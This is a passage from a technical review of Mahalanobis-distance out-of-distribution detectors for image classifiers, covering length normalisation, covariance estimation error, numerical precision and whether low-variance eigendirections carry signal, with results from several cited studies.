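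In 1,024 dimensions, normal activations have squared Mahalanobis distances of around 1,024. The zero vector can therefore be many standard deviations from a class mean and still be closer to it than most members of the class. A detector that flags only large distances can accept the zero vector and will miss other anomalies in the empty region around the mean.

Activation length and score were also clearly correlated on SwinV2-B without artificial scaling, for both normal images and anomalies. The augreg ViT showed no such correlation. The correlation helps to explain why some synthetic images, such as plain black or single-colour pictures, are hard to detect when they ought to be easy. These images contain little variation and tend to produce short activations. On a set of 17 kinds of synthetic image, the tied distance had an FPR95 of at least 10% for 10 kinds with SwinV2 and for 14 kinds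 with a ViT pretrained by CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions.

However, Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar photographs often produce longer activations than ImageNet images, contrary to earlier work on simpler networks, so anomalous activations are not always shorter than normal ones.

### Dividing by length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, adds one operation to the usual procedure.

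1. Divide each in-distribution activation by its own length: ẑ = z/‖z‖.
2. Compute the class means and the tied covariance from these unit vectors, and invert the covariance.
3. Divide each new activation by its length.
4. Compute its smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to the new class means.

The refit in step 2 is essential because the old means and covariance describe activations of a different size. The method still whitens the unit vectors, so it does more than compare angles. A nearest-neighbour detector that uses unit vectors without whitening had an average FPR95 of 48.9% on the 44 classifiers, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++.

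Dividing activations by their length can give classes the same spread. Suppose two classes have the same number of examples and the same angular spread of 0.1 radians, but one has activations of length 10 and the other of length 20. Perpendicular to their means, their standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the tied variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. An anomaly that deviates by 0.2 radians from the shorter class is 2 units off and adds 4/2.5 = 1.6 to the score, the same as an average member of the longer class. After division by length, both classes have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the anomaly adds (0.2/0.1)² = 4, while an average member of either class adds 1.

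Real activations changed in the same direction, but by less. The table gives the variance deviation defined above and the FPR95 averaged over five sets of anomalies, for classifiers that Müller and Hein took from public collections. All had been pretrained on a larger image set than the standard ImageNet.

| Classifier | Variance deviation, plain → normalised | FPR95 (%), plain → normalised |
|---|---|---|
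| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6 → 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8 → 32.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0 → 21.0 |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 → 0.14 | 25.5 → 21.0 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 → 0.08 | 43.2 → 28.1 |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2 → 38.2 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7 → 28.3 |

Normalising also moved the quantile plots closer to a straight line. Unit vectors can't be exactly Gaussian, because they all lie on a sphere, but their tails were lighter. False alarms were spread more evenly across classes. On SwinV2-B, the rejected normal images came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634 without normalising. Random rejections would come from roughly 900 classes, so false alarms were still concentrated in some classes.

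Normalising lowered the FPR95 for 41 of the 44 classifiers. The average fell by 9.6 points on near-distribution anomalies and by 6.1 on far-distribution ones. On NINCO, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. One ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive method, improved from 95.5% to 44.5%, but the average gain is still about 6.6 points without it. SwinV2 and the CLIP ViT no longer failed on the synthetic images. In a separate experiment with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, all eight classifiers improved, and the average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

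Other groups have confirmed that normalising helps on ImageNet. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that it lowered average FPR95 from 62.9% to 47.4%. The paper's own method adds a term for how much an input's distances vary between classes, which lowered FPR95 to 52.3% without normalising.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores. On ImageNet, the normalised Mahalanobis distance was the best score in 34% of comparisons and the plain distance in 6%. On smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, the normalised distance beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons for a convolutional network and 61% for a ViT, but it was rarely among the best scores.

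### Where length carries signal

Three classifiers got worse with rescaling, namely the base and large augreg ViTs and a ResNet-50. The large ViT went from 21.0% to 23.9%. Müller and Hein plausibly explain the ViT results by saying that the lengths of the ViTs' activations already roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions, so there was nothing to correct.

For the ResNet-50, however, rescaling raised the average FPR95 from 49.5% to 52.0%. The rate fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-distribution anomalies but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-distribution ones. A ResNet-101 had the same pattern, with a fall from 73.1% to 58.7% and a rise from 27.7% to 33.4%. For these networks, activation length seems to help detect images that are plainly different from the training data and to hinder detection of similar ones.

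Normalising the relative distance helped 39 of the 44 classifiers and lowered the average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%, but it was even riskier for ResNets, raising the rate by 8 to 13 points for three of them.

These losses illustrate that normalising discards information. An activation with an ordinary direction but a tenth of the usual length gets the same score as one of usual length in the same direction. Müller and Hein cite two groups that instead train networks on unit-length activations and then detect anomalies from the original length alone.

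It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from a better Gaussian fit. ConvNeXtV2-B and EVA02-B have large variance deviations, yet the plain distance works as well on them as on the augreg ViT. Across the eleven classifiers for which Müller and Hein report both variance deviation and plain FPR95, the correlation between the two is only about 0.1. The scaling experiment shows that length affects the score, but not that a classifier with a better Gaussian fit will detect anomalies better.

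Fine-tuning can matter as much as architecture. The augreg and augreg2 ViTs in the table started from the same pretrained network, but their developers fine-tuned them with different learning rates and augmentations. The plain FPR95 is 25.7% for one and 54.2% for the other. Normalising narrows this gap to about ten points, so length accounts for much of the difference.

### Choosing how much length to remove

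If length helps on some networks and hurts on others, removing part of it may be better than removing all or none. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, replace each activation by

φ_β(z) = z/‖z‖^β

and then fit and score as usual. The direction stays the same and the length becomes ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every activation has length 1, as in Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, lengths of 10 and 20 become 3.2 and 4.5, so their ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. A negative β exaggerates the differences, and a β above 1 reverses their order.

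Only relative lengths matter here. If every activation shrank by the same factor, the refitted covariance would shrink to match and all the distances would stay the same.

The best β in hindsight varied widely between networks and anomaly sets, and finding it requires examples of anomalies. Janiak and colleagues instead estimate a suitable β from two properties of the normal data.

The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, m, which measures how many directions the data occupy in a small neighbourhood. If points fill an m-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^m. The distances r₁, …, r_k from an activation to its k nearest neighbours therefore give the estimate

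m = −[ (1/k) ∑ⱼ log(rⱼ/r_k) ]⁻¹.

They use k = 50 and average over the dataset. Points on a flat sheet would give a value near 2, even in a 1,000-dimensional space.

The second is the slope s of the within-class spectrum, found by sorting the eigenvalues of the tied covariance from largest to smallest and fitting the line log λᵢ = a + s·i. If each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before, s is about −0.01. Over 768 dimensions, even this gentle slope makes the largest eigenvalue about 2,200 times the smallest.

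Across unscaled vision models, a lower product m·|s| went with better detection. To choose β for a particular model, they proceed as follows.

1. Take a grid of values of β between −2 and 2.
2. For each value, rescale held-out normal activations and compute P(β) = m·|s|.
3. Average P at the two ends of the grid.
4. Choose the value of β inside the grid where P is farthest from that average.

The curve usually rises and then falls, so the rule tends to give its maximum. For some models the curve falls and then rises, and the rule gives the minimum. If the curve has no clear turning point, they use the β with the largest P.

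The table gives their average FPR95 over the same five anomaly sets that Müller and Hein used.

| Models | β = 0 (%) | β = 1 (%) | Chosen β (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| Wider set of 21 models | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |

Most of the gain over the plain distance comes from normalising at all, and choosing β adds less than one point. In the smaller set, two augreg ViTs account for nearly three-quarters of the total gain over β = 1. For these two models, the chosen β gave the same or nearly the same result as leaving the activations alone, which avoided the harm from full normalising. In the wider set, the chosen β was better than β = 1 for 13 models, equal for 2 and worse for 6. For one large EVA02 model, it gave 40.2%, compared with 37.8% for β = 1 and 37.0% for β = 0.

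The theory behind the rule is also weaker than the correlation suggests. Across models, a low product goes with good detection, yet within a model the rule usually selects the β with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern between models need not hold within one. They argue that β should make the scores of normal inputs more stable, as measured by the variance of log D². But this variance depends on both how far activations lie from their class mean and in which directions, and the two effects partly cancel, so evening out the lengths need not stabilise the scores.

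They approximate this variance with a formula based on m, s and the curvature of the spectrum, with three coefficients fitted separately for each model. The formula's median rank correlation with the true variance was 0.54, and the agreement varied widely between models. They call the even simpler product m·|s| "necessarily lossy".

They also arrived at the product after comparing about a dozen geometric measures on vision models, many of which were closely related and trained on overlapping data. A fairer test would use new model families and another kind of input, such as text. Until someone runs one, β = 1 is a reasonable default for image classifiers whose activations vary widely in length, and β = 0 is a reasonable default for those whose activation lengths already match those of samples from the fitted Gaussians.

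## Why do the directions of least variance dominate the score?

All the variants divide squared deviations by fitted variances, so a displacement of a given size adds more to the score where the variance is smaller. For normal inputs, every direction counts equally, however little the data vary along it. In most networks a few directions hold nearly all of the variance, so the hundreds of others supply almost all of the score. If the fitting sample is small, estimation error makes the lowest fitted variances too low, which widens the imbalance. More data corrects that error but doesn't remove the rest of the imbalance.

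### Every direction counts equally for normal inputs

Along the eigendirections, the score is the sum l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d. For a normal input, lᵢ² averages λᵢ, so every term averages 1 whether λᵢ is 100 or 0.0001. For Gaussian activations with d = 768, the score has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39.

A direction's share of the score can therefore be very different from its share of the variance. In the ResNet that Kamoi and Kobayashi analysed, 9 of the 512 directions hold about 70% of the variance but contribute less than 2% of a normal input's average score.

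Summing many terms can hide an anomaly. Suppose an anomaly is displaced only within the top 100 of 768 directions, and that this adds 50 to its score. The shift is 1.3 standard deviations of the full score. On the top 100 directions alone, the standard deviation is only √200, or about 14, so the same shift is 3.5 standard deviations. The full score would have an AUROC of about 81% and an FPR95 of about 65%, compared with 98% and 10% for the score on the top 100 alone. In general, summing over all d directions when the anomaly is displaced in only m divides the shift, measured in standard deviations, by √(d/m).

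Ren and colleagues observed this pattern with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. Along the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues, the anomalies had clearly larger distances than normal images. Along the rest, the two groups had similar distances, and these terms obscured the difference in the total score, which had an AUROC of 74.98%. They reproduced the effect with artificial Gaussian data in which anomalies differed from normal points only in the first dimension. The other dimensions added only noise, and the AUROC was 83.13%.

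Using many directions helps, however, when the deviation is spread over all of them. If an anomaly's squared deviation is 10% above normal in every direction, the full score rises by 77, or two standard deviations. The score on the top 100 directions rises by only 10, or 0.7 of a standard deviation.

### A fixed displacement counts in proportion to 1/λ

A displacement of length c along axis i adds c²/λᵢ to the score on average. This amplification along narrow axes matters most for anomalies that have no preferred direction. In the gently sloping spectrum from the previous section, each of 768 eigenvalues is 1% smaller than the one before. If a random displacement is equally large on average along every axis, the narrowest tenth of the directions accounts for 54% of the increase in score and the widest half for 2%, whereas a Euclidean distance would divide the increase equally among all directions.

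If the fitted variances are correct, whitening gives normal inputs a variance of exactly 1 along every axis, so the narrow axes are no noisier than the wide ones. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, however, regard the amplification of the narrow axes as a source of noise. If an engineer applies a large pretrained image model to a narrow new task, many of its features may go unused, leaving some eigenvalues close to zero. Whitening then magnifies whatever remains in those directions.

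Amplification does harm when later normal inputs differ slightly from the fitting data. Suppose a new camera raises the variance along one axis from 0.0001 to 0.0005. The change is tiny compared with the length of an activation, but that axis now adds an average of 5 to a normal score instead of 1. If the same happened along 100 narrow axes, the average normal score would rise by 400, or ten standard deviations. The amplification would be useful if real anomalies also deviated along the narrow axes, but only experiments can show whether they do.

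### Small samples exaggerate the differences

So far the eigenvalues have been the true variances, but a detector has only estimates. The covariance estimate is unbiased along any direction chosen in advance, but its eigendirections depend on the data. The last eigendirection is the one in which the sample varies least, so the estimated variance along it is usually low partly by chance.

Marčenko and Pastur worked out the size of the effect in 1967. Let all the true variances be 1, and let d and n grow together with a fixed ratio γ = d/n below 1. The fitted eigenvalues do not settle at 1. They spread over the interval from a = (1 − √γ)² to b = (1 + √γ)², with density

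f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx).

For γ = 0.5, the interval runs from 0.086 to 2.91. A fresh normal input has a variance of 1 along the lowest fitted direction, but the detector divides by 0.086, so this direction contributes almost 12 to the score instead of 1. Integrating 1/x against the density shows that the lowest tenth of the fitted directions contributes 35% of a fresh normal input's score, and the lowest half contributes 82%, even though the data vary equally in all directions.

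El Karoui (2010), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, describes the same problem in investing. If an investor estimates the covariance of many assets from a short price history, some portfolio will appear to have very little risk. Much of that apparent safety is due to chance, so a method that minimises estimated risk will put too much money into that portfolio.

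If the true variances differ, the fitted eigenvalues have different limits, but the score has the same distribution. Whitening all the activations with the true covariance leaves every fitted Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the fitted mean and covariance transform with the data. All true variances are 1 in the whitened coordinates, so the Marčenko–Pastur limits apply there.

The twelvefold error applies only to a direction chosen using the sample. For a direction fixed in advance, the average overweighting is only twofold when n = 1,536 and d = 768, by a standard result on Wishart matrices (sample covariances of Gaussian data) that El Karoui also uses. A fixed direction has components along many fitted eigendirections, of both low and high variance, and their errors largely average out.

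The errors do not cancel completely, because taking an inverse is asymmetric. If an estimate of a variance of 1 is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it averages 1, but its inverse averages (2 + 0.67)/2 = 1.33. Taylor, Joachimi and Kitching (2012), in *Putting the Precision in Precision Cosmology*, explain that estimates near zero have enormous inverses, with no equally extreme small values to offset them. In d dimensions, the average inverse of the fitted covariance is

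E[Σ̂⁻¹] = (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) · Σ⁻¹.

(For a tied fit to K classes, n − K replaces n − 1, and the denominator becomes n − K − d − 1.)

Estimation error reduces detection because it makes normal scores more variable. Doubling every score would not, on its own, change which inputs rank highest. In the example with γ = 0.5, a displacement that would add 50 to an anomaly's true score adds about 100 to its fitted score, but the standard deviation of scores for new normal inputs rises from 39 to 111. The shift therefore falls from 1.3 standard deviations to 0.9. For large samples, estimation error multiplies the shift, measured in standard deviations, by √(1 − γ). Hotelling's test, a standard method for comparing the means of two groups, uses the same distance, and *Testing the equality of multivariate means when p>n* (2019) gives a formula for its power that contains the same factor.

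The table shows how these effects depend on the number of examples when d = 768. The eigenvalue limits assume that all true variances are 1. The last column is the factor √(1 − γ).

| Examples, n | d/n | Lowest and highest fitted eigenvalue | Fresh normal score, mean ± standard deviation | Remaining sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76,800 | 0.01 | 0.81 and 1.21 | 776 ± 40 | 0.99 |
| 7,680 | 0.1 | 0.47 and 1.73 | 854 ± 46 | 0.95 |
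| 3,072 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 2.25 | 1,025 ± 60 | 0.87 |
| 1,536 | 0.5 | 0.086 and 2.91 | 1,540 ± 111 | 0.71 |
| 853 | 0.9 | 0.003 and 3.80 | 7,893 ± 1,306 | 0.32 |

A tied covariance fitted to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in 512 dimensions has a dimension-to-sample ratio of about 0.01, so estimation error can hardly explain its performance. The ratio becomes important for class-specific covariances and for covariances fitted to small sets of trusted data.

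These figures are optimistic for real activations. El Karoui also studied data in which a random factor stretches or shrinks each Gaussian vector, much like the varying activation lengths that Müller and Hein found. The underestimation of variance was worse there than for Gaussian data. The formulas also require independent examples, but activations from neighbouring words of one text are correlated, so 10,000 of them may carry no more information about the covariance than a much smaller independent sample.

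### Fitted activations score lower than fresh ones

An engineer who looks only at the fitting data will see none of this inflation. The scores of the n fitted activations always add up to the same total:

∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (zᵢ − μ̂) = tr(Σ̂⁻¹ · (n − 1)Σ̂) = (n − 1)d.

The squared distances of the n points used to fit the mean and covariance average d(n − 1)/n, or almost exactly d, regardless of the shape of the data or how poor the fit is. *The Distribution of Robust Distances* (Hardin and Rocke, 1999) gives the score's distribution for Gaussian data in three situations. The numbers below are for n = 1,536 and d = 768.

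| Activations scored | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with the true mean and covariance | Chi-squared | 768 | 39 |
| Those used in the fit | Scaled Beta | 768 | 28 |
| Fresh normal ones | Scaled F (approximately) | 1,540 | 111 |

A threshold that accepts 95% of the fitted activations would be about 813. The average fresh normal input scores more than six standard deviations above that, so the detector would reject nearly every normal input. Raising the threshold to the highest score in the fitting data would not help much. According to *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019), nD²/(n − 1)² follows a Beta distribution for fitted activations, so it cannot exceed 1. No fitted activation can therefore score above (n − 1)²/n = 1,534, which is still below the average for fresh normal inputs. The same limit applies to any anomaly in the fitting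 data, however extreme.

If there are too few normal inputs to hold some out for the threshold, the engineer can compute the score that each fitted activation would have had if it had been left out. For a single Gaussian this needs no refitting:

D²₋ᵢ = [n²(n − 2)/(n − 1)³] · Dᵢ² / (1 − nDᵢ²/(n − 1)²).

A fitted activation that scores 768 here would have scored about 1,538 if left out.

Another option is to multiply Σ̂⁻¹ by (n − d − 2)/(n − 1), which Taylor and colleagues describe as the only unbiased correction. It brings the average score of fresh inputs back to about 768 but leaves a standard deviation of 56 instead of 39. A chi-squared threshold meant to reject 5% of normal inputs would still reject about 12%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC of a detector with one covariance, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. It can change the ranking if each class has its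 own covariance and the classes differ in size.

When the number of examples n is close to the number of dimensions d, no correction helps much. With 780 examples in 768 dimensions, the scores of new normal examples average about 60,000. Even after correction, the weight on a direction fixed in advance has a standard error of 50%.

### Singular matrices and pseudo-inverses

When the number of examples n is smaller than the number of dimensions d, a fraction 1 − n/d of the fitted covariance's eigenvalues are exactly zero for large samples, as *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) notes in a summary of the Marčenko–Pastur distribution.

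A common workaround when the covariance has no inverse is the pseudo-inverse, which replaces 1/λᵢ with zero wherever λᵢ is zero, so directions that would have had infinite weight get none. With 500 examples in 768 dimensions, the fitted covariance has at most 499 nonzero eigenvalues, so a detector based on the pseudo-inverse gives no weight to deviations in the other 269 directions. On average, 35% of the squared length of a random displacement lies in those directions and is ignored, and a displacement entirely within them adds nothing to the score.

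The scores of the fitting data also become useless. If the 500 activations span 499 directions, each scores exactly 499²/500, or about 498, regardless of its values.

A zero eigenvalue can have two causes. If the sample is too small, the true variance along that direction is unknown, and ignoring it may be reasonable. But if the network keeps some combination of coordinates constant for all normal inputs, any change in that combination is strong evidence of an anomaly, and the pseudo-inverse ignores it. We can distinguish the two cases by collecting more data from normal inputs, because the eigenvalue stays at zero only in the second case.

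Rounding turns most zero eigenvalues into tiny positive or negative numbers, so software treats every eigenvalue below some tolerance as zero. The score can depend heavily on that tolerance, because an eigenvalue just above it gets the largest weight in the sum, while one just below it gets none. Bolluyt and Comaniciu set a much higher cut-off, which keeps only the directions that together hold 95% or 99% of the variance.

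Another workaround is to add a small constant to every diagonal entry of the covariance, which raises every eigenvalue by that amount. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), on detectors for recordings of brain activity, uses 0.00001, so no direction can have a weight above 100,000. This is a mild form of shrinkage, but its strength depends on the scale of the activations. For example, activations of length 1 have a total variance of at most 1. Under the sloping spectrum described above, the smallest of their 768 eigenvalues would be at most 0.0000045, so adding 0.00001 would cut its weight by more than two-thirds.

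### Rounding in low-precision activations

Many large networks compute with 16-bit numbers, and the rounding affects the directions of least variance most. The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If rounding errors are spread evenly over an interval of that width, their variance is 0.0625²/12, or about 0.00033. This is negligible compared with an eigenvalue of 1 but can be far larger than the smallest eigenvalues.

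Suppose all coordinates lie in that range and one direction has a true variance of 0.00001. If an engineer fits the detector to 32-bit activations and later scores bfloat16 ones, rounding adds about 33 to that direction's term in the score, which should average 1. If both sets are in bfloat16, the fitted variance includes the rounding error and the term averages 1 again, but a real displacement along that direction adds only about 1/34 as much to the score as it should. The other common 16-bit format, float16, keeps eleven significant binary digits, which makes the variance of the rounding error 64 times smaller.

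The fit can also lose precision. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so eigenvalues below roughly a ten-millionth of the largest are mostly rounding error. Some may come out negative, and larger deviations in those directions then lower the score. Kamoi and Kobayashi avoided numerical instability by projecting the activations onto selected eigenvectors and computing the distance there.

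Computing the covariance as the average of zzᵀ minus μμᵀ is especially risky. For a coordinate with mean 100 and standard deviation 0.01, the two terms are both near 10,000 and differ by only 0.0001, which is too small a difference for 32-bit arithmetic to resolve. Subtracting the mean from each activation first and accumulating the covariance in 64-bit numbers avoids this problem, but it can't restore digits lost to rounding in the network itself.

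## Do the low-variance directions carry signal or noise?

The low-variance directions supply almost all of a normal input's score, so how well a Mahalanobis detector works depends on whether anomalies deviate along them. Some anomalies do, while others deviate mainly along a few dozen high-variance directions. The difference depends partly on how closely an anomaly resembles the normal data, but also on the network. An engineer can drop the score's terms for either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance directions, but can't tell from the normal data which to drop.

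### House numbers as anomalies

Kamoi and Kobayashi wanted to know why the tied distance works well even though its assumptions are implausible. They defined a partial distance, which sums lᵢ²/λᵢ over only a chosen set of eigendirections.

The 512 directions of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 were ordered from largest to smallest variance and split into the first nine and the remaining 503. The anomalies were images of house numbers.

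| Distance | Directions | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | All 512 | 93.92 |
| Tied | 10–512 | 94.05 |
| Tied | 1–9 | 88.09 |
| Marginal | All 512 | 93.92 |
| Marginal | 10–512 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean | All 512 | 89.33 |

Kamoi and Kobayashi then trained simple classifiers on the same network's activations. A classifier using only the first nine directions was right 94.1% of the time, the same as one using all 512. One using the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They conclude that the distance detects house numbers mainly from information that helps little with classification. This would also explain why the marginal distance, which uses no labels, does as well as the tied one.

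The two experiments do not use quite the same directions. The tied distance subtracts the class means before finding its eigendirections, but the classification test does not. Ten class means span at most nine dimensions, so the first nine directions in the classification test probably capture most of the differences between classes. A fairer comparison is with the marginal distance, which also leaves the means in and still reaches 93.94% using only directions 10–512.

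The near-tie between all 512 directions and the last 503 is weak evidence, because the first nine contribute less than 2% of a normal score and removing them could hardly change it. Comparing the two groups separately is more informative. The first nine directions alone reach 88.09%, and the other 503 reach 94.05%. If the terms were independent, these figures would mean that an average direction among the 503 separates house numbers from normal pictures about a fifth as well as an average direction among the nine. The low-variance directions carry signal here, but each carries only a little, and it adds up because there are so many.

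If the distance and the classifier's confidence use different information, combining them should improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN, a softmax-based score, to their marginal distance, tuned the combination on images of house numbers and tested it on Tiny ImageNet. The AUROC rose from 89.4% to 96.4% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 but fell from 85.1% to 70.0% for one trained on CIFAR-100.

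### CIFAR-10 pictures as anomalies

Ren and colleagues found almost the opposite with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, where only the top 120 directions separated the two. They also computed partial distances for every cut-off. The AUROC rose as they added directions from the top, peaked at 79.72% with the first 76, and fell to about 75% with all of them. When they instead removed directions from the top, the AUROC fell steadily. The marginal distance, which did well on house numbers, had an AUROC of only 52.88%, barely better than chance.

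They suggest that the top 120 directions hold features that differ between classes, and that the rest hold features common to all the classes and to the anomalies. In their simulation, all 1,024 dimensions have the same variance within a class, so it supports a narrower claim, that a large number of uninformative directions can hide a signal whether or not those directions have low variance.

### Does the type of anomaly explain the disagreement?

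The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different cutoffs for low variance. Directions 10 to 120 count as low-variance for Kamoi and Kobayashi but as high-variance for Ren and colleagues. An anomaly that deviated only along these directions would fit both results. But some disagreement remains, because Kamoi and Kobayashi's plots show pictures of house numbers deviating more than normal pictures far beyond direction 120.

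The obvious explanation is that house numbers are far-distribution anomalies, while CIFAR-10 pictures are near-distribution ones. The unfamiliar style of a house number may activate features that hardly vary among normal pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture differs from the normal data only in what it shows, which the network already represents in its high-variance directions.

But the two experiments also differ in the network and the number of classes. When Ren and colleagues repeated theirs with the datasets swapped, so that CIFAR-100 images were the anomalies, the AUROC of the marginal distance rose from 52.88% to 83.81%, even though the anomalies were just as near to the training data.

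Industrial inspection is a harder test for this explanation, because a scratched bottle looks much more like a normal bottle than a CIFAR-10 picture looks like a CIFAR-100 one. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) reports results on MVTec AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, some with small defects. The researchers took activations from EfficientNet-B4, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted one Gaussian to the flawless examples of each kind. At the best layer, the average AUROC was 82.9% for Euclidean distance, 85.1% after dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation, and 96.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

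Most of the gain therefore came from the correlations between coordinates, which create low-variance directions that cannot be found by looking at each coordinate separately. When Rippel and colleagues fitted Gaussians to subsets of the principal components, the components with the least variance were crucial, and a detector that used only these performed about as well as the full one. They suggest that this is why detectors trained from scratch on normal data often do poorly, because training on such data does little to teach a network features that do not vary within it.

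So near-distribution anomalies can also deviate along low-variance directions. Nearness may matter less than whether the normal data already vary in the way that the anomaly differs from them. CIFAR-10 pictures differ from CIFAR-100 pictures only in what they show, and CIFAR-100 pictures already vary a great deal in that. Photographs of flawless bottles, however, hardly vary in how scratched the glass is. Nobody has tested this conjecture directly, but it fits all three sets of experiments better than the distinction between near and far does.

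### The answer also depends on the network

Janiak and colleagues ran a broader test on vision models, with ImageNet as the normal data. For a range of values of K, they computed the FPR95 using only the K highest-variance eigendirections, then using only the K lowest-variance ones. Some models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, got its best result mainly from the low-variance directions. Every model was tested on the same anomalies, so the type of anomaly cannot explain these differences.

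They also measured how much more, on average, anomalies contribute than normal inputs along each direction. A large gap along many directions did not guarantee good detection. One version of BEiTv2, another vision transformer, had larger gaps than a second version but detected anomalies no better, and sometimes worse.

This is possible because averages don't measure how the terms vary together. Suppose anomalies score 0.2 higher on average along each of 100 directions, or 20 higher in total. For normal inputs, each term has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the terms are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 14, so the shift is 1.4 standard deviations. If the terms are perfectly correlated, the sum's standard deviation is about 141, so the shift is only 0.14 standard deviations. Large differences in activation length can make the terms rise and fall together.

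Kamoi and Kobayashi found another way in which training matters. They compared ordinary classifiers with Prototypical Networks and Matching Networks, which learn to classify an input by comparing it with a few examples of each class. The normal data were handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, and the anomalies were characters from the EMNIST dataset. For the ordinary classifier, the marginal Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 80.65% and Euclidean distance 47.48%. For the Matching Network, Mahalanobis had 57.47% and Euclidean 72.43%. Euclidean distance gives the low-variance directions very little weight, so whitening seems to have amplified noise in the Matching Network. With photographs of birds as the normal data and everyday objects as the anomalies, Mahalanobis was better for every network, though no AUROC exceeded 68%.

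### Evidence from medical images

In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) looked for the signal in what a compressed model of the normal data does not reproduce.

1. Train an autoencoder on normal activations. This small network compresses each activation, here from 384 numbers to 128, and then tries to reconstruct it.
2. Subtract the reconstruction from the activation to get the residual, r = z − ẑ.
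3. Fit the covariance Σ of the residuals of normal inputs.
4. Score a new input by rᵀΣ⁻¹r.

The normal data came from MIDOG, a collection of cell images from breast-cancer tissue. More than 90% of the residual variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions. The ratio of the anomalies' average squared residual to that of normal images, computed separately for each direction, was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones.

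This is direct evidence of signal in the low-variance directions, but it comes from a single set of far-distribution anomalies, cell images prepared by a different technique. Such anomalies were easy to detect anyway, since the plain length of the residual already had an AUROC of 99.87% on the far-distribution sets. The directions were also computed from the residuals, from which the autoencoder has removed much of the main structure, so they may not match the low-variance directions of the activations.

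Whitening the residuals raised the AUROC on near-distribution anomalies from 77.80% to 83.43%. This suggests that the low-variance directions helped there too, although whitening changes the weight of every direction. Müller and Hein's normalised distance, which needs labels but no autoencoder, reached 83.80%.

The benchmark also includes images taken with different scanners, which Di Salvo and colleagues count as anomalies. Their detector reached an AUROC of 93.43% on these images, ten points higher than on the near-distribution set, which includes other cancer types and species. A hospital that had just replaced its scanner would consider the same detections false alarms, so whether a direction carries signal or noise depends partly on what the operator wants to detect.

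### What happens when the low-variance directions are removed?

Bolluyt and Comaniciu take the opposite approach and discard the low-variance directions. They keep enough of the top directions to hold 99% of the variance, or only 95% if the eigenvalue at the 95% mark is still more than 1% of the largest. In the earlier example of a gently sloping spectrum, this rule keeps 298 of the 768 directions. The other 470, which it discards, contribute 61% of a normal input's average score.

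They tested three large CLIP-type image models without fine-tuning them. The table gives the AUROC of the full and truncated tied distances, averaged over the three models.

| Normal data | Near-distribution, full → truncated (%) | Far-distribution, full → truncated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.5 → 71.8 | 81.9 → 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 → 92.8 | 99.5 → 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 → 86.3 | 97.8 → 97.9 |
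| MIDOG | 85.6 → 86.2 | 99.8 → 99.9 |

Truncation raised the AUROC in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, normal data and type of anomaly. The gains were below one point on average except on ImageNet, where they were larger for far-distribution anomalies than for near ones. The FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 38.8% to 33.9% for far-distribution anomalies and stayed at about 74% for near ones. If low-variance directions were useful for detecting far anomalies and harmful for detecting near ones, truncation should have worsened detection of far anomalies and improved detection of near ones.

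These results are compatible with Kamoi and Kobayashi's, because a rule that keeps 95% of the variance usually keeps far more than nine directions. Both detectors use the middle of the spectrum. The comparison suggests that the lowest-variance directions were mostly noise for these models, which had never been trained to classify the data. It provides little evidence about small defects, such as a scratch on a bottle, because none of the anomaly sets contained anything similar.

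### Why can't normal data set the cut-off?

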